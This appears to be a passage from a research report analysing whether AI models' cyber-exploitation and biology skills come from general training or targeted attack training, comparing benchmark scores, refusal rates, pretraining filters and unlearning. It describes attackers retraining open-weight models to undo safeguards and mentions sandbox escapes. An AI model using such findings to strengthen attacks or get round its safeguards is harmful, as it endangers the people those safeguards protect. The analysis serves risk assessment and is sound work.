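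Results on ExploitBench suggest that Mythos Preview's lead doesn't come from a larger memory for rare facts. The two models performed about equally on it. Mythos Preview averaged 9.9 steps, while Opus 5 averaged 9.62 when left alone and 10.14 when prompted to continue. Exploits for V8 require a lot of obscure knowledge about browser internals, so a larger memory for rare facts should have given Mythos Preview an advantage here. ExploitBench does give the model the patch, which reveals where the flaw is, but the Firefox test also supplies a starting point.

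The size of each gap has two causes that the published scores can't separate:

Mythos 5 − Opus 5 = effect of any attack training that Mythos 5 had + effect of all other differences

On Firefox, Mythos 5 scored 36.0 points higher than Opus 5. Mythos 5 is probably the larger model, which suggests that the other differences between the two also favoured it. If they did, any attack training it received added at most 36 points. This limit applies only to the training Mythos 5 actually received. If it received none, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of leaving such training out, and attack training might have raised Opus 5's score by a little or a lot.

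The gap-share percentages measure how far one model had come towards another, not the proportion of attack skill that comes from general training. A bigger or newer comparison model would lower every percentage without any change in Opus 5. Measured against Mythos 5.1, which produced full Firefox exploits in 98.0% of attempts, Opus 5 closed 49% of the gap instead of 55%. Its share for full exploits on ExploitBench falls from 75% to 44%, because Mythos 5.1 produced 222 of them.

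### Mythos 5 and the later models

The most important missing fact is whether Mythos 5 practised attacks during training. When Anthropic compared the two models, it described its training policy for Opus 5 but did not say whether it had trained Mythos 5 on cyber tasks. The policies may have differed, since Anthropic would have had less reason to stress that it left cyber training out of Opus 5 if it had done the same for every model. But the contrast in its announcement would also make sense if Mythos 5 were simply the larger model.

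The documents for later models are no clearer. When Anthropic introduced Opus 5's cyber results in July, it said it had not deliberately trained the model on such tasks. It made no similar statement when it introduced Mythos 5.1's results in September. It reported that Mythos 5.1 was its strongest model yet at cyberattacks and could complete more tasks autonomously than its predecessors, but had not shown novel offensive capability.

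Opus 5.5, the direct successor to Opus 5, came out three weeks later and closed the gap. Anthropic reported that it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. In the September comparison on CyScenarioBench, 三村 lists 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5.5 was also cheaper, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it performed at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5.

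Opus 5.5 weakens the view that only a very large model can develop exploits well, assuming its price reflects its size. If Anthropic still left cyber tasks out of training, then general training took a mid-priced model from well behind Mythos 5 to at least the level of Mythos 5.1 in two months, which would be the best evidence yet for the by-product account. If Anthropic had dropped that policy, attack practice could explain most of the jump. Opus 5.5 could instead have learned from text or worked examples that Mythos models had produced.

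Anthropic's summary of the Opus 5 cyber results opened with a sentence about training that is missing from the Opus 5.5 summary. Companies drop sentences for many reasons, so the omission is at most weak evidence that the policy had changed. But it does mean that Anthropic's statements about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can't be assumed to apply to Opus 5.5.

The newest releases don't settle the question. Constantin reports that Sonnet 5.5, released in late September, was the first Sonnet model with the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's top models. Anthropic had used lighter safeguards for Sonnet 5 because it was weak enough at attacks. Stronger safeguards suggest a more capable model, though a company can also tighten them for other reasons. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying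 model with different safeguards. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 improved at finding vulnerabilities, which is another reason to think the 80% plateau on OSS-Fuzz reflects a limit of the test rather than of the models.

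## How much training on attack tasks adds

Claude Opus 5 shows how capable a model can become when its developer leaves attack tasks out of its training, but not how much those tasks would have added. Other researchers have trained already capable models further on security tasks and compared their scores before and after. The scores nearly doubled in some experiments and barely changed in others.

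### OpenAI's worst-case test

An attacker can train an open-weight model further, so a developer that tests only the version it releases may underestimate the danger. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to build the most dangerous version of it that a skilled attacker could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars and used OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods.

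OpenAI researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models on 264 capture-the-flag tasks of high-school, college or unrated difficulty, and kept the professional-level tasks for the final test. The training raised the score on the professional tasks slightly, by less than the margin of error. OpenAI's o3, a stronger general model, did at least as well as every version of gpt-oss on every security test. On five simulated networks, no model completed an attack unless the researchers gave it hints.

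Even the original gpt-oss never refused the security tasks, so refusals don't affect this result. The researchers also had the model imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3 and had it choose among several possible next steps, but neither method added more than four percentage points.

Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, overlooked hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. It had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a few hundred security tasks did little to fix these habits. This fits the by-product account, in which general ability limits attack skill.

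The experiment may still understate what attack training can do. It used few training tasks, and none involved a previously unknown flaw in real software. gpt-oss was also already good at the high-school tasks, and a model learns nothing from a task it always solves.

### Gains in smaller models

Researchers at Amazon Web Services and Monash University got much larger gains from smaller models. In *Cyber-Zero*, they trained models to imitate 9,464 successful attempts at capture-the-flag tasks. Another language model had acted out these attempts from published solutions, without a real computer to attack. In a second project, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, used only 486 attempts, but recorded them in working environments where a program could confirm each success. Both projects used the same 323 test tasks, from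 high-school to professional level:

| Starting model | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The largest of these models scored close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (37.2%) and above DeepSeek-V3 (30.3%), a much larger model that had generated all the attempts used in Cyber-Zero. It could outperform DeepSeek-V3 because the researchers kept only the successful attempts, and because the simulated computer had access to the published solution and gave hints when DeepSeek-V3 got stuck.

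Most of the tasks the trained models solved were easy. Cyber-Zero raised the 32-billion-parameter model's solve rate from 65.9% to 82.4% on high-school tasks, from 4.7% to 13.5% on university tasks and from 5.0% to 17.5% on professional tasks. The gain on professional tasks amounts to five more solved out of 40.

These models improved when gpt-oss didn't, probably because they had more to learn about working as agents. Cyber-Zero reports that its trained models read messy output better and got stuck less often, and ordinary agent training teaches both skills. Some of the gain may therefore be general agent skill that the models picked up from security tasks. Training another copy on an equal number of ordinary command-line tasks would show how much.

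### The claim that software training doesn't carry over

*Cyber-Zero* also concludes that skill at debugging and completing code does not transfer to security, based on measurements of only two models. Both are SWE-agent-LM models, built by training a coding version of Qwen2.5 on software engineering tasks. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 12.7% of the security tasks, while a Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none, while a Qwen2.5 model of that size solved 10.8%.

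The CTF-Dojo paper lists the same Qwen2.5 scores under the coding version's name. If that label is right, this is a true before-and-after comparison, and software training roughly halved the larger model's score.

However, the smaller model failed because it had stopped following instructions, which would have ruined its score on almost any unfamiliar task. The researchers then gave both software models the Cyber-Zero training, and nearly all of the deficit disappeared:

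| Model size | Qwen2.5 after security training | Software model after security training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 16.8% | 16.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 27.9% | 26.3% |

The software training seems to have made the models rigid without destroying their security knowledge. It also didn't give them a head start. This is evidence against strong transfer from that kind of training, which taught small models to work in one format. It is much weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks, which improved a trillion-parameter Kimi model even on kinds of project it hadn't been trained on.

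### Specialists against larger general models

If training on attack tasks can make up for a lack of general ability, a specialised model should be able to beat much larger general ones. Two specialised models from 2026 appear to do so, but only one was tested on anything resembling an attack.

The *XekRung Technical Report* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security model that Alibaba made from Qwen3-8B. Its average over 15 security tests rose from 72.0% to 81.0%, above the 77.6% of Llama-3.3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Most of the tests are multiple-choice exams. In the others, the model classifies known flaws, rates their severity or names the attack techniques described in a written report.

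Three tests account for about three-quarters of XekRung's improvement. The largest gain, from 25.4% to 73.4%, was in naming attack techniques, a task the model was trained on directly with reinforcement learning. On 10 of the 15 tests, it gained four points or less. Training on specific tasks improves performance on those tasks, but these results don't show whether XekRung can break into computer systems.

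OpenAegis is the more relevant case. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, built it from Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, by having it imitate successful work on real vulnerabilities. They tested it on CyberGym, with one hour to trigger each known flaw:

| Model | Parameters | Flaws triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 397 billion | 29.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 43.3% |
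| Kimi K2.7 | 1 trillion | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis | 397 billion | 58.1% |

This gain is the largest in any of these experiments, and it put a strong general model ahead of two bigger ones. It is hard to reconcile with a version of the by-product account in which targeted training adds only a little.

The result is narrower than it looks. Many of the training tasks had the same form as the test, requiring an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. Triggering a flaw is also only the first step in exploiting it. The score also depends on the software around the model. OpenAegis scored 58.1% when that software condensed the record of the model's work as space ran short, and 52.1% when it kept the full record.

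### GPT-5.3-Codex and its outside test

Results from leading companies matter more because their models start from much greater general skill. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) called the model the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The table compares GPT‑5.3‑Codex with its two predecessors. OpenAI ran the first three security tests and Irregular ran the next three. The last two rows are ordinary programming tests.

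| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Attacks on web applications (CVE-Bench) | not given | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range scenarios | not comparable | 53% | 80% |
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 64.0% | 77.3% |
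| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.6% | 56.4% | 56.8% |

OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex was clearly more capable than its predecessors, especially on the cyber range. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, however, judged it "materially similar" to both predecessors and found that it completed none of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench. It scored slightly lower than both at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the category closest to what OpenAI had trained it on.

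Irregular ran the new model in OpenAI's Codex software and the older models in its own, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair. The difference in software could have hidden a modest improvement, or it could have helped the new model, but a large gain in finding vulnerabilities should have been visible either way.

Better general agent skill could explain most of GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement on OpenAI's security tests, without any contribution from the vulnerability training. The capture-the-flag score rose by 10.2 points, but the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of general command-line work, rose by 13.3. The cyber range results are also weaker than they first appear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. Of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex solved five that GPT-5.2-Codex had not, but failed one that GPT-5.2-Codex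 had solved. An older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had already solved two of the five.

The earlier models support this reading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) describes three sharp jumps on professional capture-the-flag tasks, with GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, and presents skill at security as following from general improvements. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI trained directly to find vulnerabilities, all three jumps came before such training. However, OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't rule out that the earlier models had other practice on security tasks. The company also hasn't disclosed how much vulnerability training GPT-5.3-Codex received, and a small amount would be expected to have a small effect.

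### GPT-5.5-Cyber: more skill or fewer refusals?

OpenAI released the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security professionals in spring 2026 and the full version in June. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* called the preview the most permissive of the company's security models. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the preview was mainly meant to reduce unnecessary refusals, while the full version was also more capable.

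| Test | GPT-5.5 | Full GPT-5.5-Cyber | Refusal rate that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% | 4% |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in complex software) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 10% |
| ExploitGym (writing working exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 34% |

The last column is a calculation, not a measurement. A model's score is the share of tasks it agrees to attempt multiplied by its success rate on those tasks:

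score = (1 − refusal rate) × success rate when it tries

If GPT-5.5 were as skilled as GPT-5.5-Cyber and only GPT-5.5 refused tasks, it would have had to refuse about 34% of ExploitGym tasks (1 − 25.95/39.5) to explain its lower score. That is a high refusal rate for a company's internal test, so at least part of GPT-5.5-Cyber's gain probably reflects greater skill.

The pattern across the tests doesn't show whether the gains came from fewer refusals or new skill. A cautious model is more likely to refuse to write a working exploit than to refuse to reproduce a crash, so fewer refusals would produce the largest gain on ExploitGym. New skill would also produce the largest gain there, because GPT-5.5 was already near the top of CyberGym and had far more room to improve at exploits. OpenAI could separate the two effects by publishing the preview's scores. The change from GPT-5.5 to the preview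 would mainly reflect fewer refusals, and the change from the preview to the full version would mainly reflect new skill.

The way a test is run can affect a model's score as much as the training does. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks with a limit of two hours each. That is about 14% if the set was as large as the 869-task version Anthropic later used. OpenAI's figure for the same model is 12 percentage points higher. This gap is nearly as large as the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

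### Which models gain most

If the targeted account is right, practice on attack tasks should help once a model has enough general skill to succeed occasionally. It is also plausible that practice helps weak models most, since they have the most room to improve.

A model's size alone doesn't predict how much it gains from this training. With CTF-Dojo, the Qwen3 models gained 5.6, 5.6 and 9.9 points, from smallest to largest, and Zhuo and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more. With Cyber-Zero, the same models gained 9.9, 9.0 and 11.4 points. But the older Qwen2.5 models gained 6.0, 10.8 and 4.6 points, with the largest model gaining the least. Each figure comes from one training run and 323 test tasks, so chance could easily move it by a few points.

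Starting ability doesn't predict the gain well either. The weakest model in these studies, the smaller SWE-agent-LM, gained 16.7 points, but most of that was recovery from damage done by its earlier training. OpenAegis started from a far stronger model and gained 28.5 points, which is consistent with the targeted account. gpt-oss also started with considerable general skill but gained almost nothing.

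How closely the training tasks match the test seems to matter more. OpenAegis and XekRung improved most on tasks like those they were trained on, while gpt-oss was trained on easier tasks than those in its final test. A developer that trained a strong model on many realistic exploit tasks might therefore improve it much more than OpenAI improved gpt-oss. GPT-5.5-Cyber's gain on ExploitGym is weak evidence for this, unless the gain came mostly from fewer refusals.

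A bolder prediction of the targeted account is that good attack environments could quickly bring an open model up to the level of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAegis is still well short of that level. It triggered 58.1% of the flaws in CyberGym, compared with 83% for Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, which used different tools. But OpenAegis learned by imitating another open model, and a long run of reinforcement learning on exploits would test the prediction better.

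### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

Training on attack tasks can raise a model's score by teaching it something it couldn't do before, or by getting it to use an ability it already had. If attack training mostly brings out existing ability, then most of the skill came from general training.

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest case of bringing out a skill that a model already had but rarely used. They gave GLM 5.2, the model that OpenAegis later imitated, a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities. It covered how to inspect a program, search systematically for inputs that might break it and check the results, but gave no information about any particular flaw. GLM 5.2's success rate rose from 43.3% to 46.5%, even though each attempt lasted 15 minutes instead of an hour. The model searched systematically in only 4% of its attempts without the procedure and in almost all of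 them with it.

OpenAegis learned to work this way without being given the written procedure. It also scored 11.6 points higher than GLM 5.2 did with the procedure, though OpenAegis had four times as long per attempt. Qwen 3.5, its starting model, almost never searched systematically, so the training may have brought out an unused ability, taught a new one, or both. Yang and colleagues didn't report how Qwen 3.5 performed with the procedure, which would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

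The small amount of data in CTF-Dojo also suggests that training brought out existing ability. For the largest model, 486 examples produced 87% of the gain that Cyber-Zero got from 9,464. A few hundred worked examples can teach habits, but they can't cover much of computer security. Still, scores kept rising as the researchers added examples, so the models had not yet learned everything such examples could teach.

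Repeated attempts are another way to check whether a model already has a skill, because even one success in a few hundred tries shows that it has some version of it. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag tasks if it had 367 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning hardly made these rare successes more common, although it is expected to do so. It may have done more for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI found no material change from GPT-5.2-Codex when each model had up to 12 attempts at a task, but the capture-the-flag score in the newer model's announcement was 10 points higher. If the announcement counted single attempts, the newer model had mainly become more reliable at tasks its predecessor could already solve sometimes.

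Some failures come from missing knowledge. Zhuo and colleagues gave models published solutions as hints, with the flags removed. The hints raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on the CTF-Dojo tasks from 36.2% to 46.4%, although fewer than a quarter of the tasks had a matching solution. The model probably would not have solved all the extra tasks through better work habits alone.

GPT-5.3-Codex's success in one scenario on OpenAI's cyber range looks more like a new skill. The model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and use a flaw in it to take control. Earlier models succeeded only when the testers supplied the exact memory addresses the exploit needed. GPT-5.3-Codex found the addresses itself and completed the attack. It may have learned to do that from its vulnerability training or from the general training that improved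 its command-line work over the same period.

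## Biology and chemistry

Software attacks consist of code, so it's easy to see how programming practice could help with them. Making a biological or chemical weapon takes materials, equipment and a working physical process, none of which resembles fixing software. If general training also improves the abilities behind this kind of harm, the similarity between debugging and hacking can't fully explain why dangerous skills arise as a by-product of that training.

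Work in biology and chemistry draws on at least four abilities, and training on code and mathematics should affect them differently. Factual knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. A model learns no virology from coding exercises, though they may help it use what it has read. Reasoning and planning, such as working out why an experiment failed, are closer to what a model practices on tasks with checkable answers. Computational design, in which a scientist uses software to propose a molecule with some wanted property, is already partly programming. Hands-on laboratory skill is the least likely to benefit, because a language model can't do physical work and much of what a good technician knows has not been written down.

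### Knowledge and reasoning

Models now beat specialists on written tests of biology. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions on how to solve problems that come up in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the best model in the original study answered 43.8% of them correctly, while virologists working within their own areas scored 22.1%. Anthropic has since measured scores of 47% for Claude Opus 4.8, 56% for Mythos 5 and 59% for Opus 5. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio states that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of the group's knowledge tests.

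These scores reflect both memory and reasoning. One of SecureBio's four tests, World-Class Bio, depends more on memory because it covers facts that only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5, its largest gain on any of the four tests. The score was about the same without OpenAI's Codex software, which lets a model run code. Practice at programming is unlikely to teach a model such facts. A larger model or more scientific text in pretraining is a more plausible explanation for the gain, although better reasoning may help a model reach an answer it has only partly memorised.

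Some evidence suggests that reasoning practice helps models answer science questions. In the six-domain experiment by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, science scores rose even when the training examples came from other domains. To measure this effect in a frontier model, a developer would have to test the model on the same biology questions before and after its reinforcement learning on code and mathematics.

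Developers also have good reasons to train models on biology deliberately. OpenAI offers a separate model for life-science research, GPT-Rosalind, which it reports scored 63.2% on questions about real laboratory protocols, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's statement about what it left out of Opus 5's training covers only cybersecurity. The 12-point rise in virology from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 could therefore be a by-product of general training or come from training meant to make the model useful to biologists.

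Refusals also make the results harder to interpret. When SecureBio tested another unreleased model, it found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its tests, but did better than the new model on the questions they answered.

### Where Mythos 5 stayed ahead

Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's automated tests of biological risk and slightly beat it on some. The two also score about the same on Anthropic's index of general ability, at 162.1 and 161.3. The by-product account predicts similar biology results from models with similar general ability, but Opus 5 was well behind on software exploits. The two models tied on virology questions, which is slight evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 writes better exploits because a larger model retains more rare facts. Retaining more facts should have helped it with specialised virology too. Anthropic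 did no dedicated chemical-weapons testing of Opus 5, so its finding that the models are comparable is weak evidence about chemistry.

In one test, built with the company Dyno Therapeutics, a model receives RNA sequences, each with a number from an unnamed experiment. It must predict the numbers for other sequences, then design new sequences that would score highly. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people since 2018. On both prediction and design, Opus 5's average result was above the level that three-quarters of them reached. The sequences are unpublished, so Opus 5 can't have memorised the answers. But the task is mostly data analysis, and someone who knew a lot of machine learning but little biology might do well at it. Training on code could plausibly help a lot.

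When the work lasted longer, Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 on every measure but one. Anthropic gave each model eight earlier attempts with their grades, and 24 hours of computing time to improve on them.

The difference was much larger in an experiment with fewer fixed rules. Anthropic had each model plan and run a protein-design campaign with 24 hours and a $10,000 budget. The goal was to design 30 small proteins that bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the very similar protein GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. One run of Opus 5 gave up on distinguishing the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. The other delivered nothing and was silent for its last eight hours. Both runs got stuck repeatedly checking their own work. Anthropic describes other cases in which Opus 5 spent hours repairing a checking procedure it had built before there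 were any results to check.

Mythos 5 attempted this task once and an early version of Opus 5 attempted it twice, which is too few runs for a precise comparison. Anthropic still relied on these results and the longer RNA task in judging that Opus 5 was the weaker model for developing novel weapons and fell short of the company's higher risk threshold.

The habit that made Opus 5 fail is useful in software. Mehta and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks made the Kimi model build independent checks before accepting a result. In programming, a good check gives a quick and definite answer. No program can establish whether a new protein will bind to its target, so a model that keeps looking for certainty can use up its whole budget. Anthropic says Opus 5 excels at "verifiable, well-scoped tasks". Training on such tasks doesn't always lead to this failure, since Mythos 5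 is also a very strong programmer and avoided it. Still, the failure suggests that skill may transfer less well from checkable exercises to research in which nobody knows the answer for weeks.

### Designing proteins with code

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can bind to. To design a protein that binds a chosen target, biologists usually use specialised models such as RFdiffusion, which proposes suitable shapes. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose models could also do this work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes them as designing structures and sequences through reasoning and code.

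For one target, the model first suggested how the new protein and the target might fit together. It then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support such a fit. In the main experiment GPT-6.2 designed only the shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. A protein company, Onava, worked with OpenAI on the laboratory tests, whose results appear in the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026):

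| What the model designed | Tested | Bound the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes of new small proteins, for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (very small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New sequences for fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The figures in the last two rows are high partly because the model was altering proteins that already worked. On the harder task of designing a binder from scratch, the success rate was a little over half the 19% in RFdiffusion's original paper, though the two figures come from different experiments. On MotifBench, a computer-scored design test, 43.7% of the designs from a newer internal OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody had yet confirmed the MotifBench designs in a laboratory.

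A general model coming this close to a purpose-built one is good evidence that design ability can grow out of reasoning and programming. But OpenAI may have trained the GPT-6 models on protein problems, in which case the ability comes partly from targeted training. The 35 successes may also owe much to the specialised models. Onava could measure how much those models contributed by testing designs that started from crude, automatically generated shapes and passed through the same specialised models. If those designs bound nearly as often as GPT-6.2's, GPT-6.2 contributed little.

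For some purposes, a general model hardly needs to be able to design molecules unaided, because it can operate or rebuild the specialised tools. SecureBio asked GPT-5.6 Sol to recreate published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and its versions recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average. This task is software engineering applied to biology, so training a model to be excellent at software engineering would almost certainly make it better at this task too.

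General models have also been combined with specialised tools in chemistry. Chan and colleagues describe two systems, ChemCrow and Coscientist, that connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and automated equipment to plan and carry out reactions. They also describe how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. That model was a specialised tool, so leaving hazardous chemistry out of a chatbot's training would not have prevented this. Someone would still have to make one of the listed substances before it could be used as a weapon.

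### At the laboratory bench

Trials with human participants come closer to measuring the real danger, which is that AI could help people do things they otherwise couldn't. Early trials found little evidence of this. According to Chan and colleagues, an OpenAI study of 100 people found that GPT-4 improved performance on written tasks about biological threats at most mildly compared with internet access alone, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference in workability between attack plans made with and without a language model.

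A later randomised trial tested 153 novices in a laboratory. Those with access to models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing the tasks, although they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, however, AI-assisted novices were 4.16 times more accurate than novices who had only the internet. The contrast fits the division of abilities, since AI helped much more with analysis on a screen than with handling samples.

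The laboratory trial could still have missed a real effect. If it had two equal groups of about 76 people, and 10% of those without AI would finish a task, AI would have had to raise that share to roughly 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The trial would probably have missed a rise to 15%, which could matter if many people tried. The models were also well over a year behind those of late 2026. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that researchers overstate the barrier of unwritten skill, because current models can accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. Accurate guidance is necessary for success, but a beginner might not be able to follow it.

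Automation may also weaken the barrier by turning laboratory work into programming. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA with the intended sequences. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory built with Ginkgo Bioworks, cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. In OpenAI's separate project with the start-up Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 revised a standard DNA-copying technique over several rounds of experiments and made it 79 times as efficient. Coding skill is directly useful to anyone with a laboratory like Ginkgo's, but someone working alone with ordinary equipment still has to do the steps by hand.

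These projects also show why targeted reinforcement learning is harder in biology than in hacking. A program can check within minutes whether an exploit retrieved a hidden string. A laboratory experiment costs money and may take days, so a developer can't easily run the many thousands of attempts that such training needs. Training would have to rely on written questions and computer simulations, which leave out the physical work.

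### Removing facts from pretraining

A developer can keep hazardous biology texts out of pretraining, and general training can't easily supply the missing facts. Someone has to measure how a particular organism behaves under particular conditions, and a model that has never read the result has no reliable way to work it out by reasoning. Filtering is barely an option for cyber attack, because a good programmer can find a flaw such as a missing length check by reading the code. To remove hacking skill, a developer would have to remove much of what the model knows about programming.

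In *Deep Ignorance*, the main test of this idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on differently filtered versions of the same text. To build the filter, they used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. The simplest version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A gentler version passed suspect documents from the final stage to a small classifier, which judged their content and let harmless ones through. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, repeating some of the filtered text to reach that total.

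The researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using multiple-choice questions on harmless facts from related areas of biology. Filtering suppressed this knowledge about as well as the best methods that developers apply after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then acted as attackers by further training the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas others had typically undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The 300 million tokens amount to about one part in 1,800 of the original training text, so restoring the knowledge still took far less computation than pretraining a new model.

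The experiment's models were weak by current standards. They weren't trained with reinforcement learning and couldn't work as agents, so it remains unknown whether a model that reasons much better could use the ordinary biology left in its training text to fill some of the gaps. The finding of no harm to unrelated abilities also doesn't cover the abilities most at risk, such as legitimate work on vaccines. Texts about treating a disease share much of their vocabulary with texts about causing it, so a filter that removes every document with two suspect terms will discard some of both.

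Filtering has been less durable in a model trained on DNA instead of text. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Chan and colleagues report that after other researchers trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, it had a modest ability to recognise virus variants that evade immunity. Evo 2 had already learned general patterns from some nine trillion DNA base pairs across all domains of life, which may have made it easier to restore what the filtering had removed. If so, Evo 2 behaved more like a model with a general skill than one missing a list of facts.

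Removing knowledge from a finished model, known as unlearning, is even harder. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, explains that hazardous and legitimate science overlap inside a model, so deleting one tends to damage the other. The paper's method identifies the directions of internal activity most used in answering harmless questions, and allows changes only at right angles to them. On one model with four billion parameters, it reduced compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9% without any loss on matching harmless questions. On another, compliance fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%.

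The effect on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks was smaller. A version of the method that edits the parameters directly lowered one model's accuracy from 41.1% to 39.1% and another's from 38.4% to 31.5%, where guessing would give 25%. A model can stop complying with requests while keeping most of the knowledge behind them. The changes survived 100 steps of retraining, while a conventional method lost half its effect within 30 steps. *Deep Ignorance* used a far longer attack of 10,000 steps, but the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

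### Putting the facts back

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a user supplied it or a search tool fetched it. They also combined filtering with circuit breaking, a kind of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and each method made up for some of the other's weaknesses. But none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

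General training on reasoning makes this objection stronger. A model that reads technical papers well and keeps track of a long task gets more out of a document than the small models in the experiment could. Agents also now routinely use search. A company that runs its own model can screen what the search tool returns, but it can't do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can connect to any collection of papers.

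Filtering still requires more skill from an attacker. A novice can ask an unfiltered model a vague question and get a specific answer, but with a filtered model, somebody has to find the right documents and recognise which are reliable. People who can do that well need less help from a model. How much filtering slows a novice depends on how well the model can find documents itself.

In the trial of computer-based tasks, novices with full internet access but no AI did far worse than novices with AI, so access to published facts was not enough. If the models helped mainly by recalling obscure facts that the other group couldn't find, filtering would remove much of the advantage. If they helped by finding, interpreting and applying information that anyone could have looked up, a filtered model with a search tool would probably give novices most of the same help. Repeating the trial with a third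 group, given a filtered model that could search, would distinguish between these explanations.

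## Whether holding back attack training slows the growth of dangerous skill

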